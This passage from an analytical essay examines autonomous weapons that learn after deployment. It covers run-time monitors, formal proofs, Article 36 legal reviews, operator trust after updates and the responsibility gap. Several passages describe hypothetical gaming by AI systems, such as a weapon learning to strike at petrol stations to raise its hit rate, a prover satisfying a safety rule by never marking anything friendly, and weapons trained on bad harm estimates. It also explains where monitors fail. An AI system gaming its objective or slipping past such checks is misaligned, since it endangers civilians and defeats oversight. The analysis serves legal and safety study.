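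Whether someone is a civilian is much harder for a monitor to check. A camera measures brightness and shape, and a heat sensor measures temperature, but a person's status depends on whether they belong to an armed force and whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A farmer with a rifle and a fighter with a rifle may look identical from the air. To enforce "never attack a civilian", the monitor would need its own recogniser, which would have the same problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

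Such a monitor could still reduce errors. Suppose the weapon wrongly chooses a civilian in 1% of its attacks, and a separate recogniser misses 2% of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, only 0.02% of attacks go wrong in this way. But fog or an unusual angle may well mislead both, and in the worst case the second recogniser catches nothing, so the rate stays at 1%. Developers could freeze the second recogniser while the first keeps learning, so that the second's test results would stay valid longer, but the error bound from those tests would still depend on the number of trials.

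A monitor is more dependable if it checks something easier to measure than whether a target is civilian. People can give it a list of hospitals and schools with a 500-metre circle around each, or restrict the weapon to open sea where no civilian traffic is expected. These limits reliably prevent some mistakes, but they also rule out some lawful attacks. A list of sites also doesn't protect civilians elsewhere, such as a family in a car.

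A limit on "excessive harm" is even harder to enforce, because a sensor on the weapon cannot measure the expected civilian harm or the anticipated military advantage. A computer can estimate the harm from the size of the explosion and the number of people nearby, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable an hour before the enemy crosses it and almost worthless an hour after, although the bridge looks the same to every sensor.

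A commander can turn the judgement about excessive harm into a numerical limit, for instance by forbidding any attack when the monitor detects a person within 100 metres of the target. The monitor can enforce this limit, within the accuracy of its person detector, but it can't detect when a change of plan has made the limit wrong. The judgement is still the commander's, and when the plan changes in this way, it stays out of date until the commander revises the limit.

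Limits also leave the learned component in control of everything they allow. An aircraft can keep to its altitude, area and time limits and still attack the wrong vehicle. Run-time assurance can limit the harm caused by a bad target recogniser, but it does not improve the recogniser.

### What cheaper proofs can add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof's assumptions allow. The altitude monitor is a good candidate for it. If more than 260 metres remain at a check, the fallback will still work at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately and levels off in time. An engineer can write this argument in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker can verify every step.

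Until recently, the main obstacle was that specialists could spend years on a proof about a modest program. AI has quickly reduced this work, and it now writes large computer-checked proofs in mathematics. People don't have to trust these AI systems, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

Proofs could make retesting faster for some properties. Developers could attach a proof to every update, and the system would install only updates whose proof the checker accepted. Computer scientists proposed this in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. It suits a program that changes every week much better than a test campaign does, because checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding one. Rice's theorem implies that some harmless updates would never get a proof, so the system would not install them.

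But somebody still has to state precisely what the proof should establish. Nobody can do this for "the recogniser identifies every ambulance", because no formula picks out all possible pictures of ambulances. Engineers can state and sometimes prove a narrower property, for example that the recogniser's answer for a given picture stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 1%. That helps against small disturbances, but mud on an ambulance changes many pixels by far more than that.

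A formal statement can also be true for the wrong reason. Consider the rule "if the system has marked an object as friendly, the weapon does not fire at it". A program that never marks anything as friendly satisfies this rule, and a search for the easiest program to prove might well produce it. The proof would be valid, so the checker would accept it. To exclude that program, the engineers have to add a second requirement, such as that the system marks as friendly every object from which it receives a correctly coded reply.

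People therefore have to examine the statement at least as carefully as they used to examine the code. An AI model can help by searching for absurd programs that satisfy a draft statement, but it can't decide what an armed force wants its weapon to do. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's September 2026 software guidance requires reviewers to treat tests written by AI with the same rigour as code written by hand. The same rule would make sense for the statements that AI systems prove.

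## How lawyers review a weapon that changes

Tests and proofs can show how a weapon behaves, but somebody still has to decide whether that behaviour is lawful. Most states have a treaty duty to make that decision before they use a new weapon. Their lawyers usually examine a finished product, so when a weapon changes later, they have to work out whether their opinion still holds.

### The duty, and the states that carry it out

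Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can't use a weapon that is prohibited in all circumstances, but reviewers can approve one with conditions if it is prohibited only in some. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could permit against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

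More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine, all Western. The UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) reports that fourteen states took part in a forum on weapons reviews in 2015. The true number of states that review weapons may be higher, because states tend to keep their reviews secret. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the reviews are either.

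The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but review weapons anyway. American reviews began before the protocol existed, and a Pentagon directive now requires one for every new or modified weapon. The Lieber Institute article on reviews at the tactical edge lists the three main questions: whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned category. The U.S. government regards these reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the protocol. Buchan thinks those states still have a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to ensure respect for IHL. On his reading, they must review a weapon before fielding it but need not review it while studying or developing it.

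Article 36 covers some software that never fires anything. Buchan counts Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people as possible targets, as a means of warfare because it helps human officers choose whom to attack. He notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a similar American tool might not need a legal review of its own.

Each state reviews its own weapons. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, criticized this arrangement, warning that states could interpret the law narrowly, reach inconsistent results and so approve unacceptable technologies. Some governments have started to compare their methods. At a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). But participation is voluntary, so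 a state with a weak review procedure, or none, can stay away.

### Why a targeting system needs a wider review

A traditional review of a rifle covers the ammunition and what it does to the human body, but not the soldier's choice of target. Lawyers leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to whoever fires the weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020) explain in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the reviewer presumes this person will obey the law.

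A commander decides to activate an autonomous weapon, but its software then distinguishes tanks from tractors, so a reviewer has to find out whether the software can do this within the rules of attack. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps of a legal review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). For each targeting task, lawyers and engineers identify the rule that governs it, decide how well the weapon must comply, and test the weapon in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They also decide how much human control the task needs and who is responsible for it.

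The reviewer may approve the weapon with limits. Buchan describes an armed vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

Deciding how accurate the machine must be is harder. The law has no agreed error rate, and even the standard for people is unclear. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful, while at least two states tell their soldiers to be reasonably certain. Some lawyers want a machine to do at least as well as a trained human. Others would base the required accuracy on what happens when the machine fails.

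To judge an error rate, reviewers also need to know where the weapon will be used. A weapon that mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target has about a 1% chance of making such a mistake in a stretch of desert with ten civilian vehicles. If it examines 20,000 civilian vehicles in a city, it will make about 20 such mistakes. A reviewer might reasonably approve it for the desert and forbid it in the city.

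Buchan also warns that a system's good record of distinguishing civilians from combatants may be luck unless someone can explain why it does so well. A large enough test makes pure luck unlikely, but an explanation can still help a reviewer predict errors that the test didn't cover. For example, if the system identifies soldiers by their helmets, a reviewer who knows this can predict that it will mistake rescue workers in helmets for soldiers.

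Copeland proposes reviewing a weapon throughout its life. Lawyers would tell the designers what the law requires, determine before use whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor whether it stays lawful. Australia has revised its official guide along these lines, and in March 2024 Copeland expected the country to try out the functional step over the next one to two years.

### Weapons that keep learning after the review

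Read literally, Article 36 requires the state to finish its review by the time it adopts the weapon. If the weapon will keep learning after that, the reviewers have to predict everything that might happen to it and how its algorithm would respond, then judge whether each resulting behaviour would be lawful. Two researchers concluded in 2023 that this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

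Testing cannot cover every history that a learning weapon might have. If a weapon learns from 20 encounters, each of one of ten kinds, and their order matters, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. A simulator that ran a million of them per second would need about 3 million years. Engineers can sometimes prove something about all the histories at once, as they did when they proved that the weights in NASA's F-15 would stay within limits. But proving the same about the weights of a target recogniser would not show that it spares civilians.

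Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews after deployment. In the process Vestner and Rossi described in 2021, officials first certify the system for a limited set of scenarios. Developers then monitor it in use and report to the officials, who re-evaluate it when necessary. States that conduct reviews already generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally, and the 2023 analysis found no reason to exempt changes that a weapon makes to itself.

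But such a review may come too late. If a weapon learns a new behaviour on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, forces may use it for four days before anyone has reviewed that behaviour. This would defeat the purpose of Article 36, which is to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them.

The two researchers propose that each review cover what the weapon does now and whatever it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. If the reviewers can be sufficiently certain that the weapon won't go beyond this, the whole series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

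Suppose a gun that defends a base against drones opens fire at 1,000 metres, and learning can change that distance by at most 20 metres a day. Reviewers have approved distances only up to 1,200 metres, because beyond that the shells might fall on a village. The gun would need at least ten days to reach the limit, so the next review has to take place within ten days. If the distance has risen to 1,100 metres by then, the following review is due within five days. Engineers could also have a separate monitor enforce the 1,200-metre limit, and reviewers would then no longer need a deadline for this particular risk.

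Nobody knows how to do the same calculation for a large neural network that recognises targets. The armed force could review the weapon very often, or it could stop the weapon from learning in use and install changes only after a review. The second option satisfies the researchers' condition most reliably.

Reviewers may also be unable to reach a weapon during a battle, and each weapon may have learned something different, so each may need its own review. If each review took two hours, 15 reviewers would need a 40-hour week to review 300 munitions. Researchers are working on software that would report when a weapon has changed enough to need a review. This would save a lot of work, but the software would have to recognise which changes matter legally.

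Buchan rejects continuous review. On his reading, only a "material" change makes an existing weapon new. Lawyers must review software that defends a state's own networks again if programmers modify it so that it can attack an enemy's, but they need not review a drone again that has been made smaller and lighter to save fuel. For a weapon that learns in use, this is only slightly less demanding than Australia's approach, because somebody still has to watch the weapon continuously to notice when a change becomes material.

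### Optimisation and modification

The 2023 analysis also proposed dividing changes into optimisations, which need no new review, and modifications, which do. An optimisation makes the weapon better at pursuing a fixed goal without making it more likely to do something unlawful. A modification goes further, for instance by putting civilians at greater or different risk.

The researchers describe a weapon that locates and shoots targets, and learns to aim ahead of moving ones. If a truck drives at 15 metres per second and the shot takes 0.8 seconds to arrive, the weapon should aim 12 metres in front of it. The weapon has become more accurate and its goal hasn't changed, so this looks like optimisation.

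It probably is, but the reviewer has to know where the weapon's missed shots land. When the old version missed, it tended to hit the road behind the truck, while the new one may hit the road in front. This makes no difference on an empty road, but in a queue of traffic it could shift the danger from the car behind to the car in front. If the new version also misses much less often, the total danger to civilians should still fall.

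It would be much worse if the weapon learned to wait until its target stops, when it is easier to hit. The weapon's goal would be unchanged and its hit rate would rise, but trucks often stop at petrol stations, markets and homes, where more civilians are nearby. Under the researchers' definition this is a modification, because they would forbid the weapon to learn to attack closer to civilians than the original review allowed, even if that made its attacks more likely to succeed.

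People have made the same trade-off deliberately. Buchan discusses an Israeli system called Where's Daddy?, which tracks suspected militants to their homes because an attack is more likely to succeed there than in a tunnel or bunker. He sees a clear risk of excessive civilian harm, especially when the targets are low-ranking. A learning algorithm scored only on successful strikes could learn the same practice without anyone choosing it.

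The word "locate" causes another problem. If the weapon starts to recognise fuel trucks as well as tanks, its goal is still to locate and shoot targets, but it now shoots at different things, so a fixed goal doesn't show that a change is harmless. The useful part of the distinction is the condition about legal risk, and somebody has to measure that risk. The hit rate isn't a suitable measure, because it would also rise if the weapon learned to wait at petrol stations.

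### Learning to be more careful

The weapons lawyer William Boothby considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but not to loosen limits that reflect the rules of attack. For anything in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

Most real updates are likely to improve a recogniser in one respect and make it worse in another. In an area with 100 ambulances and 2,000 tractors, for example, a weapon might at first mistake 10% of the ambulances and 0.1% of the tractors for military vehicles, or ten ambulances and two tractors. After more learning, the rates might be 2% and 0.5%, or two ambulances and ten tractors. The weapon has become much better at recognising ambulances, but it still makes 12 mistakes in total. Somebody has to judge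 which version is better, and a lawyer might prefer the new one because the law gives ambulances special protection.

Engineers could build Boothby's distinction into the design. A frozen recogniser would have to approve every attack, and a second recogniser, which keeps learning, could only veto them. The weapon could then attack only objects the frozen recogniser had approved, however badly the second one learned. The design would not correct the frozen recogniser's mistakes. A veto can also change which object the weapon attacks, because a munition prevented from attacking one target may fly on and strike another. Still, a lawyer could review this design with much more confidence than one in which learning can add targets.

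### Whether the law allows such weapons at all

The ICRC thinks that many weapons that change after activation would fail any review. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that users can't direct an autonomous weapon unless they can foresee what will trigger it. If machine learning changes the weapon after activation, it may use force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind, and concludes that the weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature. A reviewer would then have to reject it, because conditions on its use could not make it lawful.

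This argument is strong for a recogniser that may learn to attack new kinds of objects. It is weaker for a weapon that only learns how far to aim ahead of a truck, because its user can still foresee what it will attack. The ICRC is also sceptical of weapons whose performance people can describe only with probabilities. But artillery shells scatter too, and commanders use them lawfully because they know how widely. The main difference is that a learning weapon's performance can change, while the scatter of a type of shell stays much the same, so past measurements remain useful.

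In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), the legal scholar Shin-Shin Hua reaches a more permissive conclusion from the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which is part of the rules on precautions. Hua points out that the duty's purpose is to protect civilians, and that human control is only a means to that end. If a future weapon could protect civilians better without a human override, the duty might even require armed forces to leave the override out.

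Hua imagines a weapon that plans a strike with ten expected civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses another target that seems more clearly lawful but leads to a worse result. (In the printed article, the supervisor's choice causes fewer casualties, but this is presumably a slip, because it would support the override.) Hua cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and far surpassed human players, to show that machines can find good options that people would reject.

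Go is a poor model for a weapon that learns to limit civilian harm. A program learning Go can play any number of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. A weapon would need an equally reliable measure of civilian harm, but armed forces often don't learn how many civilians a strike has killed. A weapon trained on a bad estimate could become very good at reducing the estimate without protecting anyone.

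Hua argues against overrides but would still require a weapon's compliance with IHL to be reasonably predictable, and designers to make compliance as likely as is feasible. Most human control would move to design, testing and verification. Testers would also have to try the weapon with different operators, because some people trust a machine too much and others overrule it too readily. Hua and the ICRC disagree about overrides, but both require people to predict what the weapon will do. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac noted in their 2021 study for SIPRI that states still had to work out how a legal review should evaluate unpredictability.

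### Tyres on tanks

The tyre-covered tank scenario from the 2025 West Point symposium is a good test of these ideas. The armed force could respond in at least three ways.

| Response | What changes | Is a new review needed? | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People retrain the model | Its parameters, before the new version enters use | At least a short one, to see whether the risk to civilians has changed | The new version, side by side with the old one |
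| The model adapts in use | Its parameters, during the mission | Yes, if it selects different targets, unless an earlier review covered the change | The starting model, the learning algorithm and its limits; the logs afterwards |
| A genetic search finds a new rule, which people then install | The calculation itself | Yes, because the weapon recognises targets in a new way | The text of the rule and its test results |

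Retraining is the easiest change to review, because it gives lawyers a frozen version to examine. U.S. Army lawyers must issue a new opinion if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The intended use hasn't changed, since the weapon still attacks tanks. But the effects may be different, because lorries carry tyres too, and farmers use old ones to weigh down the covers on heaps of animal feed. If the old version mistook 2 out of 2,000 such objects for tanks and the new one mistakes 40, the error rate has risen from 0.1% to 2%, which is surely a substantial change even though nobody added a new type of target.

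A model that adapts in use might learn to recognise tyre-covered tanks within an afternoon if operators marked each one it missed. Reviewers could not have examined the updated model beforehand, so they would have had to approve in advance every recogniser it might turn into, including one that attacks lorries with tyres. An enemy could exploit this. Buchan notes that someone can alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military vehicle, and a model that is learning to recognise disguised vehicles might be especially easy to mislead in this way.

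A genetic search might produce this rule, with the temperature in degrees Celsius and the length in metres:

AND(engine temperature > 60, length > 6)

The rule does not check for tyres, and it could still get a perfect score if the search used only pictures of tanks, cars and empty fields. But anyone who reads it can see that it also reports every bus with a warm engine. The reviewer can send it back before running any tests, which nobody could do with a neural network that had the same fault. Real evolved rules may be far longer, which would reduce this advantage. If the search continued in the field, the weapon could also replace the rule after it had been read by the reviewer, who would then face the same difficulty as with the adaptive model.

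### Faster reviews, closer to the front

Even a short review may take too long if the enemy changes its disguise every few days. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, the Army lawyers who wrote about the symposium for the Lieber Institute, see the U.S. Army's central review office as a single point of failure that can't keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest three reforms:

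- Legal advisers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval from more senior lawyers as the weapon matures. Lower levels could get more authority during combat operations.
- Headquarters could review a basic system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review its modifications. The Army would also define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification.
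- A small board at the central office could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI tools to help sort them.

Buchan accepts that a commander may legally conduct a review with advice from a military lawyer, but doubts that they would always know enough to do it. They have to understand the test data, possibly without being able to reach the engineers who produced them, and apply every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. In complex cases, he thinks only a team of experts away from the battlefield may be able to reach an accurate answer. Two brigades reviewing the same update might also reach opposite conclusions, and a lawyer may find it hard to refuse an update that their own unit urgently wants.

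The AI screening in the third proposal could itself miss legally important updates. If 10 out of 200 updates are legally important and the software recognises 90% of them, it misses one on average, and that update goes to the back of the queue or gets no proper review. The Army could reduce this risk by having lawyers check a random sample of the updates that the software rates as minor.

The second proposal seems the most promising for retrained models, because it could work much like the FDA's advance plans for medical software. Once the central office had set the limits, lawyers in the theatre would only have to check that an update stays within them. For the tyre-covered tanks, they would need test results on lorries, scrapyards and heaps of animal feed, which engineers could produce in hours if they already had labelled pictures. Such limits would also be one way to decide when retraining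 on new enemy tactics should require a full review, which McKee and Colclough leave open.

Delay is also more of a military problem than a legal one. Until the weapon is updated, it misses some tanks. Soldiers may die as a result, but this does not make the weapon's other attacks unlawful. If the weapon were instead attacking ambulances, commanders could stop using it without waiting for a review.

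## Whether an operator can still intervene, and who is responsible

Commanders can withdraw a weapon once they know it is attacking ambulances, but only the operator has a chance of preventing the first such attack, and a stop button alone is not enough to do that. If nobody could have prevented the attack, it isn't obvious who deserves the blame.

### What an operator needs

An operator needs to be aware of the situation, have enough time to react and have a working way to stop the system. The operator also needs to predict correctly what the system will do if nobody stops it.

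Situational awareness, as usually defined, already includes predicting the near future, and Hawley (2007) applies that definition to air defence crews in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Expectation still deserves separate attention because a system that learns in use can make it wrong even when the other three conditions hold.

Suppose an operator approves or rejects the targets that a recogniser proposes. She has a clear picture, half a minute for each proposal and a working reject button. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong, and she knows from experience that they all involve lorries at dusk. She examines those closely, catches all 50 mistakes, and approves the rest after a glance. The recogniser then learns to handle lorries at dusk but begins to mistake buses for military vehicles in daylight. It now makes 20 mistakes in 1,000, so its accuracy has risen from 95% to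 98%. But she approves all 20 because she is still looking for mistakes among the lorries at dusk.

An operator with enough time could examine each of the recogniser's proposals with equal care, but the recogniser would then save her little work. Operators can also intervene needlessly if they wrongly predict what a system will do. If a ship's gun has learned to hold its fire until a missile is closer, the crew may think the gun has failed and switch it off.

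### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers sorted objects as defective or not defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. In each round, a player could either accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

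The researchers chose the right answers at random, so players could not become experts on the objects. They could only learn when to trust the program. It was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square. A player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round

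A player who had worked out the pattern would accept only the reliable 80% and earn 3.2 cents per round.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the program's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players the remaining mistakes stayed within the old pattern, so the program might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players could go on as before and still earn 3.2 cents, or 3.4 once they noticed the improvement. For another group, some mistakes moved to objects that had been safe. In the worst case, all of the mistakes fall on objects the player trusts. A player who sticks to the old pattern then earns

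0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round

The measured results were consistent with this. Updating the program improved players' results when its mistakes still followed the old pattern. When the updated program made new kinds of mistakes, players did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate program, because they had to learn the pattern again.

These players had good conditions for relearning, because the program changed only once and they saw after every round whether its answer had been right. A model that learns in use may change again before its operator has worked out the previous change, and an operator who approves a strike may never find out what it hit.

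Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining creates new mistakes. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the first model got right that the second also gets right. The second model was always better overall, but the scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76, meaning it got 24% to 60% of those cases wrong.

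Their remedy is to penalise new mistakes during training:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible but usually less accurate, as *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) also explains. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy. An armed force that retrains its models between missions could use this method. In the field, labels are the usual problem, because the method requires knowing which of the old model's answers were right. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that trains the new model to imitate all the old model's answers. This version needs no labels, but it also preserves the old model's mistakes.

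### Whether people notice that a model has changed

An operator who notices a change can at least become more careful. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people used a face-recognition model to help them identify faces in historical photographs. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers switched at random between an old model and a much better one. After each search, participants had to say whether the model had changed since the previous one.

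Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where it had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. Yet the screen showed the number of results from each model side by side, on average 378 for the old one and 20 for the new one. The new model was better, but it helped less than one would expect. Participants found 63% of the correct matches in its results, against 56% with the old model, and made about as many false identifications with either.

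This isn't a repetition of Bansal's experiment, because participants had little time to get used to either model. Operators who have worked with one version for months might notice more. But experience can also make people slower to recognise a change. A standard formula for how a rational person should revise an opinion about a system's accuracy is

expected accuracy = (S × p + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers)

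Here p is the person's initial estimate, and S is the number of observations it counts as. Suppose an operator starts with p = 0.8 and S = 10, then sees 90 right answers in a row. She now expects 98% accuracy. If the system changes and gets only five of the next ten answers right, the formula still gives 94%. An operator who knew about the change could discard the 90 old answers and expect 65%. The formula is valid only if the system stays the same, so an experienced operator who applies it correctly after such a change will be misled.

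Real people are less consistent. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who saw after each decision whether an AI had been right. In 67% of cases, people did not change how accurate they said they expected the AI to be. When they did, the change was on average nearly as large as the formula predicts. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, since people may round their answers or not bother to report a small change.

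Operators can trust a system too much or too little after it changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident mistakes reduced trust over many later interactions, so an operator may keep rejecting a system's advice long after it has learned to avoid those mistakes.

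Operators who are told that a system has changed also need to know how its mistakes have changed. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs, who knew that they were switching between an old and a new model. They chose the new one for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. But they developed contradictory theories about what each model was good at, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), 72% of users did not know, or were unsure, what kinds of mistakes their AI assistant made, although the assistant was not changing. After ordinary retraining, testers can find out how the mistakes have changed by comparing the two versions on labelled examples, but nobody has that information when a model learns during a mission.

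All these participants were civilians doing low-stakes tasks. Trained crews may do better, or worse under stress and time pressure. The flights of NASA's learning F-15 are closer to military use. In those flights, a test pilot got into an oscillation with the aircraft, whose handling was changing as he flew it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators can have the wrong expectations even of a system that doesn't learn. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American crew fired a Patriot missile at a British Tornado aircraft, mistaking it for an Iraqi missile that attacks air defences, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot units later shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three airmen. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during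 this phase of the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles, which the units intercepted, so a crew that always overruled the system would also have done great harm.

Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, took part in an investigation requested by the responsible general, who was worried about operators who did not take in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". The investigation traced the problem back many years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

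Over about 25 years, the crews had also gradually gone from controlling engagements themselves to supervising a machine, as engineers automated more functions. Training and procedures did not keep up. In a later paper, quoted by Breaking Defense, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Blaming only the crews would be unfair, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. CNAS (2017), the American think tank that published the paper, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

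The Patriot case shows that crews' expectations of a system can be dangerously wrong even when the system is stable and its testers have found the fault. The Army could correct this by telling crews about the fault and letting them practise with it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing situations and surprises. The case can't show what learning in use does to operators, because Patriot's software changed only when people installed a new version. If its classifier had been learning in use, its faults might have changed after the training, and perhaps nobody would have known about them.

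### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators could identify people who had known about the fault or should have acted on it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there is sometimes no such person.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is in control. It describes how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves that way. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

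Matthias then argues that designers lose control step by step as programming techniques advance. The table compares his account with what people can still do at each step.

| Technique | What the designer loses, according to Matthias | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Nothing, so every error is the programmer's | Read, test and correct the code |
| Expert system with written rules | Control over the order in which the program applies the rules | Read and correct each rule |
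| Neural network | A readable record of what the system knows | Freeze the network and test it |
| Network that learns in use | The separation between training and operation | Limit its effects with a monitor, and keep logs |
| Genetic programming | Control over how the program represents and solves the problem | Choose the building blocks and the score, then read and test the result |
| Autonomous agent | The ability to watch the system and step in | Limit where and for how long it operates |

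Matthias's examples are mostly civilian. In one, a lift that learns from the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't predict this because the lift had changed its own parameters. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. But Matthias also lists the targeting systems of military missiles among the agents that act out of their creator's sight.

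He thinks human supervision doesn't close the gap, because people often can't supervise such machines. The machine may have information the operator lacks, or work too fast for a person to follow. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. So no one will be responsible for some harms, unless society blames people for things they couldn't control, which would be unjust.

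### How well the premises hold up

The principle that responsibility requires control is plausible for blame but not for compensation. Johnson (2014) reports two objections to it in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* Under strict liability, the law can make a company pay for damage it couldn't have prevented. Engineers also arguably have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products even when they can't control them. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, so these objections count against him. But paying for an accident isn't the same as being guilty of it, and a victim's family may want more than money.

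Even the control required for blame may come earlier than the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian by the time he sees her, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing in a footnote that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising the dangers.

Human control does not decline steadily along his series of techniques. He places genetic programming near the end because he thinks the designer neither knows the evolved code nor can check it for errors. But people can read some evolved programs, and control depends more on whether the program stays fixed after people have examined it than on how it was produced. A fixed evolved program gives people more control than a simple formula that keeps adjusting itself during a mission.

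Matthias also sets too high a standard for prediction. He dismisses statistical knowledge, such as the fact that 97% of lifts work almost optimally, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But people often act on statistical knowledge and take responsibility for the result. A commander who knows a weapon's error rate and sends it into a busy city can't tell which civilian vehicles it will hit, but he can hardly call the deaths unforeseeable. This objection holds for a weapon that has been tested and no longer learns. If the weapon keeps learning, the commander may not know its error rate.

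People can supervise fast or well-informed machines only to some extent. A crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, but an operator may know things the machine doesn't, such as the flight plans of friendly aircraft, and a separate monitor can enforce simple limits at any speed. Supervision fails mainly when neither the operator nor the monitor can determine something in time, such as whether the people in a car are civilians.

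Matthias is least convincing when he says that society has no choice. He expected that useful machines would have to learn during operation, but more than 20 years later, armed forces still seem to rely on target recognisers that don't. An armed force that uses them loses some adaptability but can still carry out its mission.

His remaining argument applies to a narrower class of systems that learn in use, have an unknown error rate, and make important mistakes that nobody can catch in time. The people involved with these systems may in fact lack control over the particular harm.

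### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. As Johnson summarises it, he considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The more a weapon learns from experience, the less its programmers can predict or control it, so at some point it becomes unfair to blame them. The commander who sends it into battle doesn't choose its targets. Blaming the machine makes little sense, because it can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because somebody must be responsible for the killing in a war.

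Sparrow's argument is a serious objection to a weapon that learns which targets to attack. It is much weaker against landmines and other autonomous weapons that follow simple fixed rules, because their users can know quite well what will set them off. Nobody thinks a landmine's autonomy excuses the soldiers who laid it or the commander who gave the order. The argument therefore supports a ban on letting targeting software learn in use better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

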